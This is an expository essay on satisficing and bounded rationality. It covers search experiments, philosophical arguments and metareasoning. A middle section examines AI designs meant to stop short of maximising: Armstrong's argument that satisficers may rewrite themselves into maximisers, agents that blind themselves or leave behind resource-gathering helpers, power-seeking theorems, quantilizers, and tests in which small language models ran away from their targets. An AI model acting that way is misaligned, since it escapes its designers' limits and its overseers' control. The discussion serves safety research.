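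Rosenfeld and Kraus report that the overwhelming majority of the programs used boundedly rational strategies, even though the students could have programmed the optimal ones. They conclude that aspiration adaptation theory describes the programs better than optimal methods or other theories of bounded rationality. But each problem has a single overall goal, either to minimise total cost or to maximise total profit. The problems therefore don't test how people handle goals they can't combine, which is what the theory was designed for.

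Using the wrong threshold in the television problem need not add much to the cost, either. If there is always another shop to visit, the best policy has an average total cost of 789. Accepting any price up to 900 raises that average to about 820, and accepting only prices up to 700 raises it to about 837.

### An experiment on search

It is hard to tell from someone's choices alone whether she is satisficing. Suppose a shopper always looks at jackets A, B and C in that order, and takes the first one she rates at least 7 out of 10. She rates them 7, 9 and 8. She will take A whenever it is available, and B when only B and C are available. A utility function that ranks A above B and B above C fits these choices, although she rates A lowest. If her search order can vary and nobody records it, any pattern of choices is compatible with satisficing. As Dean (2017) notes in *Testing the Satisficing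 Model Using Web Browsing Data*, a test needs other data, such as a record of the search.

For *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) collected data of this kind from undergraduates at New York University. Students chose from sets of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a calculation with 3 or 7 additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35.

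In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option about 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the maximum. They missed the best option in 7% of rounds with 10 simple options and in 65% of rounds with 40 complicated ones.

In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. Their payment depended on their selection at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option, so their changes of selection showed how the search was going.

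In 90% of rounds, the students never switched to a worse option, which suggests that they evaluated options one by one. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a reservation value for each type of set. Students mostly stopped searching once they had found an option above this value and continued if they hadn't. This rule matched about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue for simple options and 78% for complicated ones, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

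The researchers also considered whether students had examined every option but miscalculated. A model of such errors, fitted to the data, predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complicated options 44% of the time. They actually missed it 81% of the time.

A fixed reservation value is consistent with both satisficing and optimal stopping. To distinguish the two, we need to know how the value changes with the circumstances.

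| Operations per option | 10 options | 20 options | 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
| 7 | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

Students settled for less when the calculations were harder, as an optimal searcher would. But they also held out for more when there were more options, which an optimal searcher would not do, because the next option is just as likely to be an improvement whether 5 or 35 remain. In the second experiment, an optimal searcher would also have lowered its standard as the round went on, because later changes of choice were less likely to affect the payment. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that students did this.

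They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through more of a large set helps people learn what is available. The students may instead have based their standard on what they expected the set to contain. The best of 10 amounts drawn in this way is worth about $12 on average, and the best of 40 about $17. On either explanation, the students had a workable standard without calculating the best one.

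Satisficing may not fully explain when people stop searching in other tasks. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that the participants' stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

### Taking less when more is free

Simon's agents stop early because they lack time or knowledge. Some philosophers have asked whether it can be rational for an agent to choose a lesser option when it knows which one is best and could have that one just as easily.

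Michael Slote argued in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that it can be rational to choose a good enough option when a better one is available. In one of his examples, a fairy-tale character gets a wish and asks only that he and his family be comfortably well off for the rest of their lives. He could have asked for more, but Slote doesn't think he was irrational to stop there. Philip Pettit replied to the 1984 paper, in the same symposium, that someone who judges one option to be better has a reason to choose it, and needs some other reason to choose the worse one.

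The example seems plausible partly because great wealth might do the man no good. If he thinks it would bring him trouble, or simply doesn't want it, comfort is his best option, and he maximises by choosing it. David Schmidtz distinguishes moderation, which is wanting only a modest amount, from satisficing, which is settling for a modest amount. Slote needs a man who thinks more money would make his life better, all things considered, and who still doesn't ask for it. Pettit's reply is convincing against that version of the case. If a utility function represents everything the man cares about, it assigns the larger wish a higher number, and no other consideration favours the smaller one.

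Schmidtz defends satisficing as a strategy for people with limited time and many goals. Someone who stops looking at houses once she finds a suitable one has more time for her work and her friends. She accepts a less than ideal house so that her life as a whole goes better. But if she can have either of two houses on the same terms and thinks one is better, this strategy gives her no reason to take the worse one.

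Michael Byron's collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004) includes essays for and against satisficing. In one, James Dreier argues that satisficing makes sense in ethics but not in a theory of rationality. Morality may require a person only to do enough good, because she can have non-moral reasons for not doing more. But what rationality recommends already depends on all her reasons, so she has no further reasons that could justify doing less.

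Even if satisficing is justified only because it leads to better results overall, the house hunter doesn't need to be able to calculate those results. A strategy can work well even if the person using it can't prove that it does, just as an aspiration level of 0.8 is optimal in the earlier example whether or not the agent knows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between a normative standard, which we use to evaluate decisions, and a prescription, which also takes account of what people are able to do. For instance, the axioms of arithmetic are the standard for adding correctly, but they are a poor way to teach children to add. Maximising can likewise remain the standard for judging the house hunter's strategy, even if trying to maximise would be bad advice for her.

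Pettit's argument also leaves room for satisficing when there is no best option, as when an agent receives whatever number below 1 it names.

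## Designs for agents that stop short of the maximum

Satisficing also appeals to people who design artificial agents, because a machine that needs only nine paperclips could apparently make them and stop, while one that maximises the number of paperclips it makes always has a use for more metal and energy. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that the first machine might not remain a satisficer.

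### Turning into a maximiser

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 from each paperclip and accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9, such as one with a 90% chance of ten paperclips. Armstrong's argument is about an agent like this that can also rewrite its own program.

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. So the expected number of paperclips is at least as high if the agent becomes a maximiser as if it stays a satisficer.
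3. If the agent has a plan that reaches its target, it can therefore also reach the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self.
4. The plan may be complicated, while rewriting itself may be simple for an agent that already improves its own program.
5. Becoming a maximiser may therefore be the easiest way to do well enough.

He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to ban every version of this move. He allows one exception, where other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

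The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but staying the same may be acceptable too, so it doesn't quite establish that satisficers "want" to become maximisers. The agent's choice depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If it considers modest plans first and takes the first acceptable one, as Simon's satisficer does, it may never consider rewriting itself. The second step also assumes that the new maximiser can find the best decision. A bounded agent could do worse after the change, just as it would run out of time in chess if it insisted on finding the best move.

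Sometimes, though, an agent can reach its target only by changing how it makes decisions. BruceyB, a commenter on the post, imagined a game-show contestant called Sally who accepts anything worth at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, but can refuse them and get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She could also reach her target by committing in advance to refuse the 9, but then she would play this game as a maximiser would.

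### What counts as enough

Armstrong's argument applies to an agent whose threshold is a level of expected utility. Other commenters suggested capping the utility function or rewarding only a range of outcomes. The table compares versions of these rules on three plans.

| Rule | Exactly 9 paperclips | 1% chance of 1,000 | Exactly 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an expected number of at least 9 | Accepts (9) | Accepts (10) | Accepts (1,000) |
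| Maximise the expected number, ignoring any above 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Maximise the chance of making 9 to 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a capped utility function gains nothing by becoming an ordinary paperclip maximiser. In Sally's game, its expected utility would be 8.5 either way. But it also has no reason to avoid the change, because 1,000 paperclips are as good to it as 9. Only the agent with a target range has a reason to avoid the change, since a paperclip maximiser would overshoot the range.

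Armstrong replied that agents of these kinds are already maximisers, with bounded utility functions. He warned that such an agent might "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has. If it is never quite certain that it has made nine, it can always raise the probability a little by checking again or guarding them better, so a range that limits how many paperclips it makes does not limit the resources it uses to make sure.

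Another proposal is an agent that maximises until it meets some criterion and then stops. The commenter who suggested it noted that the agent may first build helpers to gather resources, and that these may carry on after it stops. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above a threshold forever doesn't solve this problem because, as Armstrong pointed out, the agent could then blind itself so that no new information lowered its estimate.

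Giving an agent several goals does little to stop it from becoming a maximiser. Suppose an agent needs at least 9 paperclips and at least 5 staples. Maximising paperclips alone might leave it without staples, but it could instead maximise the smaller of its two surpluses over these targets. Any plan that makes this smaller surplus positive on average meets both targets on average.

### Favouring the larger set of outcomes

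Even if a satisficer never becomes a maximiser, it may share some of a maximiser's tendencies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any order. A maximiser goes right in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three outcomes are on the right.

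Their satisficer chooses with equal probability among all the outcomes that reach its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3. In two of the six orders, death has a utility of 0, so only the two fruits qualify and the agent goes right. In the other four, death and one fruit qualify, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right. Going left is therefore never more likely than going right.

The general theorem concerns a larger set of options that contains *n* copies of a smaller set. Roughly, this means that there are *n* ways of swapping outcomes that each turn the smaller set into a different part of the larger one, without changing which options are available overall. Among all the ways of reassigning any utility function's utilities to the outcomes, those that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set than from the smaller one are at least *n* times as numerous as those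 that make it less likely to.

This tendency holds for any rule under which the probability of choosing each option depends only on the options' expected utilities. Maximisers follow such a rule, as do utility minimisers, random satisficers, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. So does an agent that ignores utility and picks at random, so the tendency doesn't imply that an agent values having more options.

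Turner and Tadepalli describe the tendency as seeking power, because staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes within reach. But the theorem counts every reassignment of the utilities equally, and designers don't choose utilities that way, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular system will seek power. They also say that their results don't prove that people will build systems that seek power. The agent must also be able to reach the larger set of outcomes. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to its rewards could have made it leave.

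Simon's satisficer doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because its choice also depends on the sequence in which it examines its options. If it always considers the ghost first and has a threshold of 3, it accepts death in four of the six orders, which reverses the tendency. A designer could steer an agent towards modest options by having it consider them first, but would need some way to identify them.

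### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed getting this information from examples of ordinary behaviour. She called her agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. The agent needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

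Suppose human traders are equally likely to choose any of 10,000 trading plans, and only the ten most profitable would crash the market. A human trader has a 0.001 probability of choosing one of those ten, while a profit maximiser is certain to choose one. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so its probability of causing a crash is 10/100 = 0.1.

No arrangement of the ranking could make this worse. Let *γ*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its cost, which can't be negative. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of 0. Its probability *P*(*a*) of taking any action is therefore at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*, and so:

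expected cost = Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = (expected cost of the base distribution)/*q*

With *q* = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the expected cost is at most 0.1. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are costly, or to include the cost in the utility function.

MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among rules with this kind of guarantee. Suppose a rule gave some action a probability above *γ*(*a*)/*q*. If that action were the only costly one, the rule would break the limit. So every rule that keeps the guarantee for all possible costs must cap each action's probability at *γ*(*a*)/*q*, and the best such rule gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

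A bounded agent can draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the best, which gives this guarantee without ranking every action. The probability that a given action appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its probability on a single draw, so the same limit applies.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a later critique, objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. It also argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it gives. The cap does limit benefits as well as costs, since a quantilizer's expected utility is also at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution if utilities can't be negative. But benefits and costs needn't rise together. If the ten plans that cause a crash were spread evenly through the ranking, choosing from the top 1% would raise profits and leave the probability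 of a crash at 0.001. The objection is strongest when the most profitable plans are also the most harmful, as in the first version of the example.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is useful only if actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause harm. If human traders caused a crash 2% of the time, then with *q* = 0.01 the limit on the quantilizer's probability of causing one would be 2, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

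Repetition weakens the guarantee, partly because risks accumulate. Ten independent choices, each with a 0.1 probability of a crash, give a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, of at least one crash. For ten human choices, the probability would be about 0.01.

The other problem is worse and arises when harm requires a series of actions. Suppose a crash requires three particular moves in a row, and human traders make each with a probability of 0.001. They would make all three one time in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each move separately could make each with a probability of 0.1, and so make all three one time in a thousand, which is a million times as often as the human traders.

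The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans. The probability of the three moves is then at most 100 times the human probability, or one in ten million. But the agent must draw its whole plan from the top 1% of human plans, however many moves the plan contains, so it has less room to improve on human play at each move.

Quantilizing also partly addresses Armstrong's worry. If people would hand a task to a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. But a base distribution drawn from programmers who often build maximisers would offer much less protection. The guarantee also covers only the quantilizer's own choices, and other people could still build maximisers.

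Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers also tend to favour larger sets of outcomes if the base distribution is uniform over the options. Their proof doesn't cover a base distribution of human actions, which could give most of its weight to modest options.

### Language models with a target to hold

A few experiments have examined whether existing AI systems can aim for a set level. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step it received the current state, its rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

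In the simplest task, each model had to keep a quantity near a target. It could add to the quantity or do nothing, while random changes moved the quantity up or down. It got 1 point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded.

When the models had to keep two independent quantities each near a target of 100, both sometimes pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above its target. In another, it began making each addition to the second quantity 5 units larger than the last, with a few interruptions, and that quantity finished 10,978 above its target. Near the end of that run, it added 325 units in a single step, gaining 325 points but losing more than 100,000.

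In a separate task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. The task had no target level, but balancing the goals earned the most. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one goal from the eleventh step on, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, who ran the tests, report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that an explicit hint to balance the goals helped significantly, but some failures remained. Once a model had started to fail, it usually didn't recover.

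Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures by reading the logs and present selected examples without overall failure rates, so their results don't show how common the failures are. Both models were small and from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced them. The researchers also instructed the models to "optimise for the best rewards", so the experiment didn't test an agent designed to accept a good enough result.

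Pihlakas and his co-authors suggest that the models may be biased towards maximising a single quantity without limit, or may simply be continuing the pattern of their own recent answers. The second explanation fits the most extreme run better. An agent maximising its reward would have stopped adding when each step lost it thousands of points, whereas a system continuing a pattern would go on from 310 to 315 to 320, as GPT-4o mini did. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that their results concern behaviour and not the mechanism behind it. As one follow-up, they propose removing the reward signals and showing the models only the state of each quantity.

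## Counting the cost of thinking

Satisficers and quantilizers settle for less than the best option, at a level that they or their designers choose. An agent can instead keep maximising, but subtract the cost of thinking from what the thinking achieves.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in *Rational Decisions* (1952) that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" because they take less computing, a remark quoted in Halpern and Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011). Good later distinguished two standards, according to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Type I rationality is the ordinary maximisation of expected utility, which ignores the time and effort of thinking. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

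### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this trade-off exact in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They defined the value of a computation as:

(expected utility of the best action after it) − (expected utility of the action that looks best now) − (cost of the computation)

Suppose option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 13 or 5, with equal probability, and a calculation will show which. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that has to act now takes A. If the agent calculates first, half the time it finds that B is worth 13 and takes B, and half the time it stays with A. It then gets (13 + 10)/2 = 11.5 on average, so calculating gains it 1.5 before subtracting the value of the resources used. The agent should calculate if those resources are worth 1, but not if they are worth 2.

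A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If B were worth either 9.5 or 8.5, the agent would gain nothing by finding out which, because A is better in both cases. If B were worth either 18 or 0, its average would still be 9, but the calculation would be worth 4.

When the agent calculates, it works out what follows from what it already knows, without gathering new evidence. A logically omniscient agent would know B's value from the start, so no computation would be worth anything to it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example of what the standard theory misses by assuming such an agent. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 doesn't change what the agent believes about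 the secret, so their value is zero under the usual formula for the value of information. But they leave about a million combinations to try instead of a trillion. At one per second, that takes 12 days instead of 35,000 years, so the digits are valuable once the theory includes the time spent trying combinations.

An agent that applies the formula to one calculation at a time, and stops when none is worth the effort, can stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, and B is worth 7 plus two unknown amounts, each equally likely to be +3 or −3. One calculation reveals the first amount and another reveals the second. After the first calculation, B's expected value is either 10 or 4, which is never higher than A's, so the formula gives that calculation a value of zero and the agent never starts. But if the first amount is +3, B is worth either 13 or 7, and the second calculation is worth 1.5.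 Planning to do the first calculation, and the second if the first amount is +3, is therefore worth 0.75 before subtracting anything for the effort of calculating.

### Deciding how long to think

An agent could avoid this mistake by comparing whole plans for thinking, but that takes more thought. Even using the simple formula to decide how long to think takes some thought, because the agent has to work out what it might discover and how likely each result is.

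*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting regress. Suppose an agent wants to maximise *U*, finds that this takes too much computation, and decides to maximise *U* − *C* instead, where *C* is the cost of evaluating each plan. Solving this new problem has its own cost, *C*′, which the agent has left out. If the agent subtracts *C*′ as well, it faces a third problem, and so on without end. Ortega and his colleagues add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before. Economists including John Conlisk and Barton Lipman have also discussed the regress, Lipman in a 1991 paper called *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*.

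One answer is to stop at some fixed level that takes little effort. Suppose half of an agent's decisions are like the first example, where thinking adds 1.5 through a better choice but the effort subtracts 1. In the other half, the effort also subtracts 1, but thinking can't change the choice. Always thinking gains 0.5 half the time and loses 1 half the time, for an average of −0.25, so never thinking is better. But if a quick check that subtracts 0.1 can tell the two kinds of decision apart, checking first and thinking only when it can help gives an average of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15.

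The agent could also ask when the check itself is worthwhile. But even if it always knew when to think without checking, it would average only 0.25, so further reflection could add no more than 0.1. The regress has no last step, but further steps soon add little. This answer works only if the check reduces utility by a small amount. If the check reduced it by 0.3, checking first would average −0.05, and the agent would do better never to think at all. An agent that doesn't know these numbers can't be sure that it has stopped at the right level.

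Another answer is to learn in advance when thinking is worthwhile. A chess player who has played thousands of games can sense which positions are worth ten minutes' thought, without working it out during the game. Russell and Wefald developed a method for doing some of this reasoning beforehand, so that a program can quickly estimate what a computation is likely to achieve. Learning also uses resources, but the agent can spread them over many decisions. If learning a policy uses 1,000 units and the policy saves 0.15 units per decision, the agent breaks even after about 6,700 decisions. This helps little with decisions people make only a few times, such as choosing a career.

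Ortega and colleagues give a third answer, in which the agent never calculates the cost of thinking. It tries to maximise *U* until it runs out of time, at a moment it can't predict, and then acts on the best plan it has found. An outside observer can describe the result as if the agent had maximised *U* − *C*. This ends the regress because only the observer's description includes the trade-off. It doesn't help an agent decide when to stop thinking if the agent has that choice.

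### Choosing a program instead of an action

A designer can also solve the problem for the agent by choosing its program before it has to act, including any rules for when to stop thinking.

Russell and Subramanian argue that this is the right standard, and that type II rationality demands too much. They interpret type II rationality as requiring a chess player with one minute per move to spend that minute on whichever line of analysis leads to the best move. If some obscure line would reveal a winning sacrifice, the player would have to go straight to it, but the player can't know which line that is without analysing many others.

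Halpern, Pass and Seeman describe a similar problem. An agent is asked whether a given number is prime. It wins $1,000 if it is right, loses $1,000 if it is wrong, and receives $1 if it passes. The best program for any particular number is one that prints the right answer without any calculation. To avoid this, they let the agent be uncertain about how long each program will take and whether its answer will be correct. Suppose a quick test costs $5 and is right 90% of the time, and a perfect test costs $300. The quick test is worth 900 − 100 − 5 = $795 on average and the perfect one $700, so the agent should use the quick test. Representing this uncertainty requires mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 15 is prime.

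Russell and Subramanian compare programs over all the situations that the agent might meet. Let *M* be a machine and *E* a set of environments with a probability for each. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in one of those environments. The program *l*\* is bounded-optimal if:

*V*(*l*\*, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) for every program *l* that *M* can run

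A slow program scores badly on this measure without a separate penalty for thinking, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but loses on time gets the score for a loss. At least one program always meets the standard of having the highest expected score, because a computer's memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, that number is 2^67,108,864.

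### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has several ways of reading a postcode, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using the best reading it has so far.

If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, it should use the most accurate method that finishes in time. If instead each second carries a fixed penalty *c*, it should use the single method with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the method's accuracy and *t* its running time.

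When it is uncertain when the next letter will arrive, running several methods in turn can be better than running only one. Suppose one method takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and another takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine rejects the current letter if it hasn't read it by the time the next one arrives.

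| Program | Chance of sorting a letter correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick method only | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Careful method only | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Quick, then careful | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.715 |

In the last row, the machine has only the quick reading if the next letter arrives after 1 to 5 seconds, and it has the careful reading if the letter arrives later.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. At the best sorting speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly. They assumed a formula for how accuracy improves with running time instead of measuring it on real networks, so the 7% illustrates the method and doesn't predict what a post office would gain.

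### When the best program is too hard to find

Finding the optimal sequence for the sorter is easy. Russell and Subramanian's general method takes a number of steps that grows with *n*²*L*, where *n* is the number of networks and *L* is their total running time. For 40 networks that take from 1 to 40 time units, *n*²*L* is about 1.3 million. But they had already limited the search to programs that run some of the 40 networks in a fixed order. A designer who wants the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer has 2^67,108,864 candidates and has to know how each would perform against every likely opponent.

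So finding the best program can be much harder than solving the problem it is meant for. The designer is also a bounded agent and has to decide how long to search, which starts the regress again. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger classes of program.

They propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine *k* times as fast, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine. The same constant *k* must work for every sufficiently complex environment. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they call a method polynomial whether it takes *n*² or 4*n*² steps.

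This makes it possible to build a program without knowing the deadline. The designer finds a good program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seconds and so on, and the agent runs them in that order. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds. The first five programs take at most 31 seconds in total on the original machine, or 7.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The faster machine therefore finishes the 16-second program before the deadline, and its answer is at least as good as any that the original machine could have produced in 10 seconds. The same argument works for any deadline, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing it. If there is no deadline but each second of thinking lowers the agent's utility, the agent also needs an aspiration level to decide when to stop.

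Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the weaker standard is useful only if *k* is small. It also doesn't help the designer find the separate programs for each deadline, which may be hard to do.

The objection doesn't refute bounded optimality as a standard, since a program can be the best one for a machine even if nobody can identify it, though the same is true of the best move in chess. As practical guidance, bounded optimality is better than type II rationality mainly because a designer searches for the program only once and the program may run millions of times. The designer can also bound how far the program falls short of the best one. Russell and Subramanian show that if a sorter's learned reading methods are all within 0.01 of the best ones for their running times, and its estimates of their accuracy are within 0.005, then the finished program is within 0.01 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.02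 of the optimum. This assumes that future letters resemble the ones the sorter learned from. A program designed for one set of environments can do poorly in another, so the designer still has to model the agent's world.

### Limits on memory

Halpern and his co-authors distinguish two ways of adding limits to a theory of choice. One is to reduce the agent's utility for the computation it does, as in the primality example. The other is to leave its utility unaffected by computation but restrict what it can compute, usually by treating it as a finite automaton. This is a machine that has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them in response to each input, and has no memory beyond its current state.

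Andrea Wilson applied this idea to decisions in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014). In her model, the world is permanently in one of two conditions, and the agent receives a long series of signals about which it is before it must decide. An agent with unlimited memory would take every signal into account. Wilson found that the best automaton with *N* states ignores all but the strongest signal in favour of each condition. Its states form a line, and each strong signal may move it one step towards the corresponding end. Once it reaches an end, it is very unlikely to leave.

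Suppose two jurors each have five states, from 0 (convinced of innocence) to 4 (convinced of guilt). The defendant is guilty. One juror starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. The early evidence points to innocence and moves them to states 0 and 1. The later evidence points strongly to guilt and moves the second juror to state 4, but the first is stuck in state 0 and votes to acquit. They reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, although each is making the best possible use of five states.

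Deducting utility for computation can produce a similar result. Suppose a juror gains 1 unit of utility from a correct verdict and loses 0.03 for each piece of evidence she considers, and each piece favours the correct verdict with a probability of 0.7. If she has to fix the number of pieces in advance and goes with the majority, her average utility is 0.67 with one piece, 0.694 with three and 0.687 with five. She should consider the first three and ignore the rest, so first impressions decide her verdict.

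Halpern, Pass and Seeman also studied automata in a world that changes. At each step, the agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that pays 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Conditions change with probability 0.001 per step. The agent doesn't see its payoffs, and it gets one of four signals about the conditions only when it takes the risk. Their automaton plays safe in its lowest state and occasionally leaves that state to explore. In every other state, it takes the risk, moving up after the most encouraging signal and down after the most discouraging one.

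An agent that always knew the conditions could average at most 0.5, because conditions are bad half the time, and an agent that ignored the signals would average 0. The automaton averaged more than 0.15 with two states and more than 0.4 with five. These results used the best exploration rate for each number of states, but Halpern and colleagues report that the exact rate made little difference with five or more states.

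Limited memory can also change how agents should treat each other. If two agents with unlimited computing power play the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, they always defect in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that two automata can cooperate almost completely, as long as their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

### A price on information

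Ortega and colleagues model the limit differently, by charging the agent for moving away from what it would have done without thinking. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the probability that the agent would choose option *a* by habit or at random, and *p*(*a*) the probability after it has thought. The agent chooses *p* to maximise:

Σ *p*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − (1/*β*) Σ *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how much information it takes to turn *p*₀ into *p*, and *β* sets how cheap information is. The solution is:

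*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*)·exp(*βU*(*a*))

The symbol ∝ means the agent works out the right-hand side for every option and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. When *β* is 0, the agent acts as it would have without thinking. As *β* grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the best option.

Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, and the agent would toss a coin if it didn't think about the choice. It picks the better option with probability *e*^*β*/(*e*^*β* + 1), which is 73% when *β* = 1 and 99% when *β* = 5. The table shows why it doesn't always pick the better option when *β* = 1.

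| How often it picks the better option | Expected utility | Information cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 73% | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

In ordinary expected utility theory, randomising is never better than picking the best option. It is better here because being certain of picking the best option takes more thinking than the gain is worth.

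The agent can follow this rule without calculating any of these sums. It draws an option from *p*₀ and accepts it with probability exp(*β*(*U*(*a*) − *U*\*)), where *U*\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the better option, and it accepts the worse one 37% of the time when *β* = 1 and less than 1% of the time when *β* = 5. This is a randomised form of satisficing, and the number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. But the agent has to know *U*\*, or at least a level of utility that no option exceeds.

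The logarithm in the cost comes from an assumption that costs add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Narrowing them to one in 100, and then to one in 100 of those, has twice the cost of the first stage alone. But an agent that draws options at random needs 10,000 draws on average to find one option in 10,000, and only 100 to find one in 100. If each draw has the same cost, the total rises much faster than the formula implies. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, *β*, can represent all the limits on an agent's thinking, which is a strong assumption if some of those limits are on time and others on memory.

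### Whether people think this way

An essay on bounded optimality in the online magazine Edge argues that people look irrational partly because we compare them with a standard that no real agent could meet. It claims that human thinking is finely tuned to make the most of limited resources, an idea psychologists call resource rationality. This is an empirical claim as well as a claim about standards, since people could have limited resources and still use them badly.

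Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested the idea in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning* (2022). Participants planned a route on a computer screen and used a mouse to uncover what each location was worth, so the researchers could follow their planning step by step. The researchers compared these records with the best strategy for a planner whose reward is reduced by each planning step. People changed their strategies to suit the problem, broadly as the optimal model predicted, and no single rule of thumb explained their behaviour as well. But they also departed from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers suggest may be due to further, unidentified mental limits.

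The experiment by Caplin and colleagues on choosing among sums of money also gives mixed support. The students settled for less when the sums were harder to work out, which fits a cost of thinking. But they held out for more when the lists were longer, which doesn't fit the standard model of costly search.

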